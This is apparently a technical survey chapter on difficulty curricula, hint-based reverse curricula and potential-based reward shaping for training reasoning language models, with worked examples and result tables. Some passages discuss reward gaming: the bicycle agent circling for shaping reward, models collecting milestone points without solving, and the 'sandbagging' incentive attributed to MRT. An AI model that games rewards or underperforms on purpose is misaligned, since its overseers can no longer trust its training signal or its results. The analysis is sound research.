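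Ordering examples by difficulty has helped less in supervised learning. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) found that easy-first, hard-first and random orders performed about equally well in standard training. Easy-first had a clear advantage when training time was short or the labels contained errors. Order probably matters less in supervised learning because an example produces an update however hard it is.

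### Following the model's success rate

A fixed schedule requires developers to guess how quickly the model will improve. An adaptive schedule chooses problems based on the model's success rate during training. A simple example is the *DAPO* filter, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Self-Evolve, which Parashar and colleagues used for comparison, aims for problems the model solves about half the time, where GRPO's signal is strongest.

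With the Qwen model, Self-Evolve reached 13.8% on hard Blocksworld problems, 17.8% on Countdown and 48.6% on MATH. Only the MATH result came close to the best Gaussian schedule. With Llama, it was slightly ahead of the Gaussian schedule on MATH, at 33.1%, but far behind on Countdown, at 27.5%. Parashar and colleagues argue that solving a problem half the time doesn't prepare a model well enough for the next level. They also found that Self-Evolve needed careful tuning for each model and dataset. Their results come from small models and one adaptive method, so they don't show that fixed schedules are better in general. The two approaches can also work together, as adding E2H to *DAPO* reduced the share of training batches with zero advantage.

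Both approaches depend on estimates of difficulty, and success rates are least informative for the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is about an 82% chance that 20 attempts will all fail. The problem then looks the same as one the model can never solve. Human labels avoid this, but a problem that people find easy may be hard for the model.

### Starting near the end of a known solution

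If no suitable easier problem exists, developers can make one from a hard problem that has a reference solution. They give the model all but the last part of the solution and ask it to finish, then start it earlier in the solution as it improves. This method is called a reverse curriculum or a hint-decreasing curriculum.

Suppose a solution requires ten decisions and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It gets all ten right with probability 0.3^10, or about once in 170,000 tries. With groups of eight rollouts, only about one group in 21,000 contains a success. If the model is given the first nine decisions, it has to make only the last and succeeds three times in ten. Then about 94% of groups contain both successes and failures.

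Once the model has mastered the last decision, the starting point moves back by one decision. The model then has two decisions to make, but it almost always gets the second right, so its success rate is again about 0.3. The first success takes 3.3 tries on average at each of the ten stages, or about 33 tries in total. Mastering each decision takes further practice, but the model doesn't have to become perfect. If it gets each learned decision right 90% of the time, its success rate at the start of the final stage is still about 12%.

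Reverse curricula also help assign credit to individual steps within a rollout, which ordering whole problems does not. Under an outcome reward, a failed attempt at an easy problem still penalises its correct steps. When a reverse curriculum leaves the model only one decision to make, the reward depends on that decision. This benefit shrinks as the starting point moves back, because more decisions share the same reward. At every stage, a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward.

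In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that the starting point may not have to move. They selected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that led to at least one success when used as a hint. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints. The model learned to continue from the hints but not to imitate them. The table gives the model's success rates on the same hard training problems without hints.

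| Training problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, with and without hints, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Adding hints to the hard problems also raised accuracy on new problems, from 31.0% to 37.8% on the HMMT 2025 competition. Supervised fine-tuning on the full human solutions had the opposite effect, leaving the model with a pass@1 of only 2.0% on the hard problems.

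Qu and colleagues offer an explanation for why practice from the middle of a solution helps a model that starts from the beginning. Reasoning models often go back and recheck earlier steps, so a rollout that starts from a hint can include practice on the part the hint covered. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rework the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on those without, as their explanation predicts.

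The main limitation is that the method requires reference solutions, which may not exist for the problems developers most want a model to solve. Qu and colleagues also note that a hint may not be enough when the model lacks knowledge needed for the solution.

### The theory of exponential and polynomial cost

The ten-decision example suggests that a curriculum can turn a product of difficulties into a sum. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result for a simplified language model. Each problem has d inputs and a solution of k steps. At each step, the model picks one of roughly d items and combines it with its result so far. In parity, for example, the model must determine whether k secret bits out of d contain an odd number of ones. Before training, the model picks uniformly among the allowed items,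 so it follows the correct path with probability of order d^−(k+1). The exponent includes an extra 1 because the model must also choose when to stop.

The theorem covers reverse curricula and depth-increasing curricula, which begin with the first step of the solution and gradually add later ones. Up to logarithmic factors, direct training needs at least d^(2k+2) samples, while either curriculum needs at most (k + 1)d². The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps under direct training, but only polynomially under either curriculum.

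The exponent is twice as large as in the success probability because wrong paths can reach the right answer by luck, which in parity happens half the time. Training has to detect that a correct first choice leads to slightly more reward than a wrong one, and detecting a difference of size g takes about 1/g² samples. The difference is about d^−(k+1) in direct training but about 1/d within a curriculum stage, so d² samples are enough for a stage. In a simulation with eight bits, three of them secret, both curricula succeeded after 76 samples and direct training after about 1.6 million.

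The theorem makes strong assumptions: the model already performs each operation perfectly, and training changes only how it selects the next item. The lower bound for direct training applies to a single large update by plain gradient descent, while the curriculum gets k + 1 updates, so the theorem does not rule out that many smaller direct updates would need fewer samples. The curriculum also gets a checker for the correct intermediate result at every depth, which direct training lacks. This brings back some of the detailed supervision that a sparse reward was supposed to avoid.

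The gains were much smaller when Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The table gives pass@k as a percentage, averaged over nine values of k from 1 to 256.

| Training | Countdown | MATH | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a curriculum | 36.0 | 36.3 | 8.3 |
| Depth-increasing curriculum | 40.5 | 38.2 | 8.4 |
| Hint-decreasing curriculum | 42.6 | 33.8 | 9.2 |

On MATH, the hint curriculum scored lower than no curriculum with one attempt (4.3% against 7.0%) but higher with 256 attempts (68.3% against 64.4%). It may have increased the number of problems the model can sometimes solve while making it less reliable on each one. A developer who needs a correct answer on the first attempt would be better off without the curriculum.

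### When mixed problems order themselves

Developers may not need to order the training problems if they cover the right range of difficulty. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model trained on problems of different lengths together and rewarded only for the final answer. Let L be the number of steps in a problem and Δ roughly the probability of getting each step right. Once the model starts to favour the correct steps, the expected reward is about Δ^L, and the main part of the update is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ).

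Short problems produce useful updates first, and these updates also raise Δ for longer problems. In the ten-decision example, practice on shorter problems might raise the chance of each correct decision from 0.3 to 0.8. The model would then solve the full problem about once in nine tries, without any hints. But the factor 1 − Δ shrinks as the model masters the short problems, so their updates become smaller. If the next problems are only a few times longer, they begin to produce updates before those from the short problems fade, and learning continues smoothly. If they are much longer, training can stay on a plateau for a long time before performance suddenly improves. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a related result for training without reinforcement learning, in which mixed data has the same effect as an explicit curriculum.

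Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct quickly learned to multiply three- or four-digit numbers, but after 1,000 updates on five-digit problems alone, its accuracy was still zero. When they mixed all lengths from three to nine digits, the model learned them in order of length and made some progress even on the longest. When the mix contained only three-, six- and nine-digit problems, accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero.

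The *POPE* results seem to conflict with this, because adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, in which the model keeps improving on problems that already earn rewards while its progress on the others stalls. In a small experiment with one hard problem, adding an unrelated easy problem made the hard one much slower to learn. However, adding the 1,000 easy problems raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 49.6% to 61.9%.

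The results probably differ because of how the problems relate to each other. Multiplying six-digit numbers uses the same procedure as multiplying seven-digit ones, while two competition problems may have little in common. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory varies only problem length, and that hard problems may require rare skills that easy ones don't. The *POPE* mixtures also combined problems the model could already solve fairly often with problems it almost never solved, and the theory predicts a plateau when the gap in difficulty is that large. But adding problems of intermediate difficulty is not always enough. The equal mix in the E2H experiments contained all four difficulty levels and still finished 23 points behind the best schedule on hard Countdown problems.

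## Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A task curriculum gives the model more successes to learn from, but an outcome reward usually doesn't show which steps of a solution were good. Researchers working on robots and games found a type of step reward that provably doesn't change which policy is best. The trainer assigns a number to every state and rewards each step by the change in that number. The best policy stays the same even if the numbers are wrong, so the trainer doesn't need to withdraw the reward later. But the proof covers less of language-model training than some papers assume, because algorithms such as GRPO process rewards in ways that fall outside it.

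### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent would almost never reach the goal by chance, so they added a reward for moving towards it. At first they did not penalize the agent for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning reward on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other.

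Suppose an agent earns one point for each metre it moves toward a distant goal. By circling on a path 40 metres across, it can earn about 40 points per lap for as long as it keeps its balance. If it also loses a point for each metre it moves away from the goal, it earns nothing over a full lap.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule and traced several known failures of reward shaping to rewards that break it. The rule starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

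F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task itself. Adding F to the task's reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal.

The proof adds up the shaping reward over a whole attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

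The sum telescopes: each potential in the middle is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves. In a task that never ends, the final term, γ^TΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that a single lap can still earn some shaping reward when γ is below 1. But circling forever can't earn more total shaping reward than any other way of riding.

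The same result holds for individual actions. The best achievable return after action a in state s, written Q*(s, a), satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where R is the task reward for the step, E is an average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

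This is the equation for the best return in the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

In a task that ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) no longer vanishes. If final states have different potentials, this term adds or subtracts reward depending on where an attempt ends. The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes this solution to a 2017 paper by Grześ.

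Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other transformation based on single steps, apart from rescaling the task's reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their work by describing all the transformations that preserve the best policies.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. A misleading potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make the agent explore in the wrong direction for a long time. A good potential gives the agent a head start. In Q-learning with a table of values, shaping is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ, if the agent chooses actions only by comparing their values.

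### Two solutions with the same shift

For a language model, a natural choice of potential is the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from the text so far. Suppose γ is 1 and the estimate starts at 0.2. In a failed solution, it rises to 0.5 after the first step and falls to 0.1 after the second. In a correct solution, it rises to 0.5 and then to 0.9. When a solution ends, its potential becomes zero.

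| | Failed solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 |
| Second step | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Ending | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Total shaping reward | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Outcome reward | 0 | 1 |
| Total reward | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Both totals shift by −0.2, the negative of the starting potential. The extra reward that the promising correct solution receives along the way is later subtracted in full.

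That final reset to zero also protects against a scorer that the model can fool. Suppose two solutions start with an estimate of 0.2, and a polished but wrong one ends at 0.9 while a terse but correct one ends at 0.3. Without the reset, shaping adds 0.7 to the wrong solution and 0.1 to the correct one, for totals of 0.7 and 1.1. Doubling the weight on shaping changes the totals to 1.4 and 1.2, so the wrong solution scores higher. With the reset, increasing the weight never changes the order.

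### Potentials that change during training

An estimated chance of success changes as the model learns. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. If Φ_k is the potential in use at step k, the shaping reward becomes

F_k(s, s′) = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The sum still telescopes because each state has one value, which the agent gains on arrival and loses on departure. Suppose the estimate for a partial solution rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the model is at that point. If the trainer adds 0.5 on arrival and subtracts 0.7 on departure, the model loses 0.2 points, and the loss depends on which states the solution visited. Using 0.7 both times avoids this.

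This result covers only potential-based rewards. Changing any other kind of bonus over time does not by itself guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Fading out a bonus, as the method PIES does with arbitrary advice, is a separate way to protect the original task.

In language-model training, the scorer usually changes between batches rather than mid-rollout, so each rollout is easy to score with one version. Problems can arise when the trainer reuses stored rollouts. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If the trainer updates a stored rollout's arrival values but keeps its old departure values, the sum no longer telescopes and the guarantee is lost. If it recomputes both with the current potential, the ordinary theorem applies at that moment. The model is then trained on a series of differently shaped tasks with the same best policy, and the theorem doesn't show whether that training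 will be stable.

Bahrpeyma also warns about potentials that depend on the learner, such as its current success rate. With such a potential, the extended theorem applies to a much larger process that includes the learner's internal state, and doesn't by itself guarantee that the best policy for the original task stays the same. Freezing the potential for each batch avoids this problem within that batch.

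The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, so training can still go badly when all its conditions are met. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked with neural networks, though in theory it should make no real difference.

### Why the shaping reward cancels in GRPO

GRPO compares rollouts that start from the same prompt. If the trainer adds up the shaping reward over each rollout, every rollout in the group gets the same −Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, and the standard deviation doesn't change either:

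[(r_i − Φ(s₀)) − (mean(r) − Φ(s₀))] / std(r) = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, shaping with the potentials above changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and −0.2, but the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight fail, each receives a total of −0.2 and the group still produces no update, so potential-based shaping has no effect in either case.

The milestone reward that Clay and colleagues wrote for one AIME problem had a large effect because it didn't cancel. A failed rollout kept the points for the milestones it reached, so failed rollouts could score differently and the model could learn from them. This also meant that a version of the model that never found the answer could still collect points. The potential form would have subtracted the milestone points at the end of each failed rollout, removing both the incentive to settle for partial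 credit and the signal that helped the other version learn.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, also distinguishes one-time bonuses from repeated ones. A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which attempts score highest. Repeated bonuses are riskier in tasks that end, because they can reward an agent for delaying the end.

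Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, cite the shaping theorem in support of a reward that does affect GRPO. They trained a reward model to judge how well organised and efficient a correct solution is. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 0.8 + 0.2q, where q is the judged quality, between 0 and 1. For three models, this raised average accuracy on sets of mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.9 points compared with an outcome reward alone.

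They derive the reward by treating quality as a potential and adding up its changes over the rollout. But they leave the finished solution's potential in the sum, although the theorem requires setting it to zero. They give the question a potential of zero, so setting the solution's potential to zero as well would have made the whole sum zero. The gains therefore come from the term they should have removed. Their claim that the set of best policies stays the same is wrong, because the outcome reward is equal for all correct solutions, while theirs is higher for those judged better. Still, every correct answer earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so a model able to solve a problem reliably would do best by solving it.

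### Crediting each step

Shaping can affect GRPO training when the trainer gives each step its own advantage. There are two common ways to do this, and the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays unchanged for only one of them.

The first is to add up the rewards from a step to the end of the rollout. With γ = 1, the shaping part of that sum telescopes to −Φ(s_t), so the step's credit is R − Φ(s_t), where R is now the outcome reward. Φ(s_t) is fixed before the model chooses its next words, so subtracting it can't favour one choice over another on average. Even a poor potential therefore doesn't change the direction of the average update, and a good one makes the update less noisy.

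The second method credits each step only with its own change in potential, Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), or with R − Φ(s_t) if it is the last step. The table shows both methods applied to the two solutions above.

| Solution | Change in potential | Credit for this step alone | Credit from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Failed | 0.5 to 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Failed | 0.1 to ending | −0.1 | −0.1 |
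| Correct | 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Correct | 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 0.9 to ending | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The single-step method rewards the good first step of the failed solution, while the sum penalises it for what came later. But the single-step method depends on the potential being accurate. If the scorer wrongly gives 0.1 after a sound second step, the model loses credit for that step, and no later term corrects the error. In PPO, the sum corresponds to λ = 1 and the single-step method to λ = 0. In Manvi and colleagues' experiment, λ = 0 helped only with the more accurate critic.

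The same difference helps explain a result that seems to contradict the theorem. Singh and colleagues used changes in the estimated chance of success as rewards. These look like potential-based rewards, yet accuracy fell when the team weighted them heavily. The team added each change directly to the credit of its own segment, so the theorem did not guarantee that a large weight would leave the best policy unchanged.

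The changes did contain useful information about individual steps. Singh and colleagues compared the part of the update that no reweighting of whole rollouts could produce with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.84. When they shuffled the same scores among the steps of each solution, the average similarity fell to −0.01.

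### Normalisation, clipping and learned potentials

A telescoping sum is easy to break in code. The process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises step scores across the whole group before adding them up. Dividing every score by the same number is harmless, but subtracting the mean changes each rollout's total in proportion to its number of steps. In the worked example, the six shaping rewards average about −0.07, so subtracting that average adds about 0.07 per step. Splitting the same reasoning into ten more steps would add about 0.7 to the total before the division. If the average were positive, subtracting it would favour solutions with fewer steps.

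Clipping extreme rewards can bring back the bicycle's mistake. Suppose a trainer limits each shaping reward to between −0.3 and +0.3. A model that raises its estimated chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9 in four equal steps earns 0.8. If it then makes an error that returns the estimate to 0.1, it should lose 0.8 but loses only 0.3. Repeating the cycle earns 0.5 each time. (PPO's clipping works differently, since it limits the size of the update after the trainer has computed the rewards. The theorem doesn't cover that either.)

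A learned potential can be inaccurate and still leave the best policy unchanged, which is a major advantage over a learned reward. But Bahrpeyma notes that a network won't necessarily learn to give finished attempts a potential of zero. A network trained to predict success will tend to give a convincing finished solution a high score, so the trainer has to set the final potential to zero explicitly.

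### Progress under a different solver

In 2024, Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed progress rewards, which modify the single-step method by using a second model, called the prover. The potential is the prover's chance of success when it continues from the partial solution. If the model in training would succeed 1% of the time after one step and 2% after another, a few continuations would rarely reveal the difference. If a stronger prover would succeed 20% and 70% of the time after the same steps, the difference is much easier to see.

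The trainer adds the prover's change in success to the credit of the step that caused it. Since later terms don't cancel it, a progress reward can push the model towards steps that suit the prover better than the model itself. Zhang and colleagues adapt a theorem from this work that describes when such a signal helps. For one small update, the expected improvement is at least proportional to

Var(A_aux) + E[A_aux · A_π]

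where A_aux is the extra advantage, with its weight included, and A_π is the model's own. The first term is large when the extra signal distinguishes between the steps the model might take. The second is positive when it tends to favour steps that also help the model. A prover that succeeds from everywhere contributes nothing, and neither does one that always fails. A prover that prefers clever steps the model can't follow up may make the second term negative.

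The bound assumes an idealised update and a separate parameter for every action in every state, so it can help in choosing a prover but can't predict gains for a real network. It also concerns only the improvement from a single update, not whether the best policy stays the same.

### How SHAPE scores a solution

Computing potentials from continuations takes a lot of compute. Even when Singh and colleagues cut the number of continuations at each point from four to one, continuations still made up 70% of generated tokens. The model scored 6.8 points lower than outcome-only GRPO when both used the same number of tokens, and 2.2 points lower when both had the same training time.

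Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, use much shorter continuations and add pressure to be concise. Their method has five steps:

1. It cuts each rollout into segments at tokens where the model was unsure what to write next, as measured by entropy. The smaller models use 8 segments and the larger one 16.
2. At each cut, the model has to stop reasoning and answer at once, within about 16 tokens. The share of correct answers over several tries is the potential Φ.
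3. Each segment gets a discount γ_k that falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer.
4. The credit for segment k is A_k = R + α(γ_k Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)), where R is the outcome reward and α is 0.3.
5. Within the segment, tokens with higher entropy get a larger share of this credit.

Because of the discount, the shaping part of the credit equals the gain in potential minus (1 − γ_k)Φ(s_{k+1}). For a long segment with γ_k = 0.9, raising the potential from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a shaping credit of 0.17, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 gives only 0.11. A long segment that starts and ends at 0.9 gets −0.09. This encourages the model to finish once it can answer the question.

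The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and average tokens per solution. MRT, an earlier method, also uses the chance of success at intermediate points.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

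SHAPE was more accurate than GRPO by 2.6 to 3.8 points and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. Splitting rollouts into eight segments instead of one increased training compute by 17%, much less than full continuations do. The SHAPE models trained on mathematics also beat their GRPO counterparts on science questions and programming problems.

This potential takes little compute, but it measures whether the model can answer immediately, which may be a poor guide to whether it would succeed if it kept reasoning. A step that sets up the right equations may earn no shaping reward because it doesn't improve the immediate answer. Such errors would cancel on average if SHAPE added up the shaping rewards to the end of the rollout. Because it credits each segment with only its own change, they can bias training, although the outcome reward and the low value of α limit the damage.

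Ai and colleagues argue that MRT encourages "sandbagging", in which a model lowers its chance of success to get a bonus for recovering. By their account, MRT gives segment k the credit R + α(R − Φ(s_k)). But if the trainer measures Φ(s_k) before the segment begins, as in SHAPE's own formula, the bonus is the sum of the shaping rewards from that segment to the end of the rollout. A segment that lowers the chance of success then gets less credit on average, because fewer of the rollouts that contain it succeed. Sandbagging would be rewarded only if the bonuses also accumulated from segment to segment. In the experiments, the potential fell between segments more erratically under MRT, with spikes late in training, but this doesn't show that recovery bonuses were the cause.

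### Whether SHAPE keeps the guarantee

SHAPE doesn't keep the theorem's guarantee, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a variable discount changes the policy. Adding up the shaping rewards over a rollout shows why:

Φ(s_K) − Φ(s₀) − Σ(1 − γ_k)Φ(s_{k+1})

The last term depends on the length of the segments and on how soon the potential rises, so two correct solutions to the same problem can get different totals. SHAPE's analysis also allows the final potential Φ(s_K) to be above zero. A constant discount of 0.9 wouldn't restore the guarantee, because SHAPE doesn't discount later rewards to match. If it did, the sum would telescope even with a variable discount, but the outcome reward would also shrink with length. The guarantee would then apply to a different task, in which long solutions are worth less.

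Ai and colleagues prove a property they call task consistency in place of the theorem. If potentials lie between 0 and 1 and α is below 0.5, any correct solution earns more total reward than any wrong one. With α = 0.3, a correct solution earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3. A model that could solve a problem every time would therefore still earn the most reward by solving it, though some correct solutions would earn more than others.

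Real models can't solve every problem every time, so a task-consistent reward can still favour a less accurate approach. Suppose careful solutions are right 80% of the time and earn 0.85 when right, while shorter ones are right 77% of the time and earn 0.95. If wrong solutions earn nothing, the careful approach averages 0.68 and the short one 0.73, so training would favour the short one even though every correct solution earns more than every wrong one. Potential-based shaping that meets all the theorem's conditions can't cause this reversal.

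Accuracy rose in the main results, so any loss of this kind was smaller than the gains. But when the discount was made stronger, so that it could fall to 0.7, performance collapsed and solutions on AIME 2024 shrank from 6,164 tokens to 4,580. At that discount, even a step that raises the potential from 0.625 to 0.875 gets a slightly negative shaping reward, because 0.7 × 0.875 is less than 0.625. Penalising real progress in this way is a plausible cause of the collapse, but Ai and colleagues go too far in calling it mathematically inevitable, because the outcome reward still favours correct solutions.

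Their ablations compare several discounts but don't include γ_k = 1, which would remove the per-step penalty and leave only the change in potential. Without that run, it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy gain comes from better credit for individual steps and how much from the pressure to be concise.

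## Changing the reward during training in games and robotics

A potential-based reward can stay in place throughout training because it doesn't change which policy is best. Most helpful rewards don't have that form. A bonus for standing upright, or for following someone's advice, can make a bad policy score highest if it stays in place. Researchers in games and robotics have therefore often used such bonuses early, then trained on the reward they wanted. The early reward doesn't have to be right, as long as the policy learns something useful from it and the final stage lasts long enough to correct any bad behavior it causes.

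*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward curriculum as a series of decision problems M₁, …, M_N with switching times T₁ < … < T_{N−1}. The problems share the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and differ only in their rewards. The agent trains on M₁ until step T₁, then on M₂ until T₂, and so on, ending with M_N.

Fading is a gradual version of the same idea. At training step k the agent receives R + w_k B, where R is the task's reward, B is the bonus and the weight w_k falls from 1 to 0. Fading a potential-based bonus in the middle of an attempt can break its guarantee, as can any other change to the potential between arriving at a state and leaving it. Bahrpeyma avoids this by treating the weight as part of the potential, so the bonus becomes γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s). Changing the weight only between attempts also avoids the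 problem.

### Learning to stand before learning to win

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) describes simulated bodies, including humanoids, that learned physical contests by playing against each other. The reward that mattered was for winning, but a humanoid that can't stand will almost never win by moving at random. The researchers therefore added an exploration reward for basic movement skills. At time t of a match that ends at time T, the agent received

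α s_t, plus (1 − α)R if t = T

where s_t is the exploration reward, R is the reward for the result, and α falls gradually to zero. In a typical run, the exploration reward lasted for only about 10% to 15% of training.

The researchers removed the exploration reward early because the opponent in self-play improves along with the agent, providing a natural curriculum that a hand-made reward could override. When they trained agents without fading out the exploration reward, the agents learned different behaviour. The reward had no terms for many of the complex behaviours that emerged from competition, so agents that kept earning it had less incentive to develop them.

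### Turning advice into a potential

A person may find it easier to give advice, such as "move right or down", than to assign a number to every state. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any advice into a potential, called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). The potential Φ(s, a) scores an action in a state. The agent learns it the way it would learn a value function, but with the advice's sign reversed as the reward. Once learning has converged, on average

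Φ(s, a) = −R_advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this shows that the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R_advice(s, a), so the agent receives the advice itself, apparently with the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the guarantee doesn't hold. Shaping lowers the value of each action by its potential, and here the potential differs between actions. To find the best action, the agent has to add back each potential's current value, which changes as the agent learns. The 2015 paper claimed that the amount to add was the potential's initial value, so no correction was necessary if every potential started at zero.

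Suppose moving towards the goal is worth 0.9 and moving away is worth 0.3, but bad advice has pushed the potential for moving away to −1. The shaped value of moving away is then 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the agent prefers it. Behboudian and colleagues tested this kind of advice on a grid of four squares. An agent using DPBA never settled on the best route, even when they made it explore more.

Adding back the current potential restores the guarantee but removes the benefit of good advice. Suppose the agent learned an action's shaped value when the action's potential was −0.6, and the potential has since fallen to −1. The shaped value contains a bonus of 0.6 and the correction subtracts 1, which leaves the recommended action 0.4 below its true value. In the experiment, the corrected method always found the best route, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

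### How PIES fades advice

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES):

1. The agent learns its ordinary action values Q from the task's reward alone.
2. It learns Φ separately from the advice, with the sign reversed as before.
3. When it picks what looks like the best action, it chooses the one with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). Recommended actions have a negative Φ, so this raises their score.
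4. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero.

PIES keeps the reward fixed and fades the advice out of the agent's choices, so strictly speaking it is not a reward schedule. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent converges to the best policy under the same conditions as one that never had advice, however bad the advice was. But the guarantee doesn't limit how long the agent will take to recover, and it offers little for large neural networks, which may not reach the best policy even without advice.

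PIES found the best route on the small grid despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a grid of 400 squares and in cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. However, the researchers chose C based on the quality of the advice, so a developer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to guess C. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50.

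An alternative is to adjust the bonus according to how well the agent is doing. Bahrpeyma describes a method in which a teacher changes the weights of auxiliary rewards as the student improves, with reported gains in simulated navigation and real off-road driving. None of the additive shaping methods in Bahrpeyma's review both adjusts the reward by measured performance and guarantees that the best policy stays exactly the same, though Bahrpeyma doesn't regard the two as incompatible.

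### Task first, good behaviour later

Robot developers often have the opposite problem, because some terms they want in the final reward hinder learning early in training. A robot arm that lifts objects should move smoothly, but if it loses points for jerky movement, it can avoid the penalty by keeping still. If it learns this before it has ever lifted an object, it may never learn to lift one.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, therefore add the behaviour terms later. Their reward is

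r = (1 − w) r_task + w r_behaviour

The weight w is zero in the first stage and rises to its target in the second, over 200,000 steps in the main experiments. The task reward can be dense, so this order is not the same as going from sparse to dense rewards.

The second stage begins when progress on the task levels off. The program smooths the recent task rewards and fits a line to them with a method that limits the influence of outliers. It switches when the slope stays below 0.001 for ten checks, provided the task reward is more than 1.5 times that of a random policy. Without this last condition, the program could switch during the flat start of training, before the agent has learned anything.

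The experiments used two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, on simulated tasks from three collections. The 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite included spinning an object and running, with a penalty for large actions. In the mobile robot tasks, the robot had to reach a goal among obstacles while keeping to a reference speed and path. The four ManiSkill3 tasks used a robot arm to move objects, with penalties for jerk, effort and abrupt changes in commands.

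| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (w = 0.5) | Task reward, maximum 1 | 0.419 | 0.594 |
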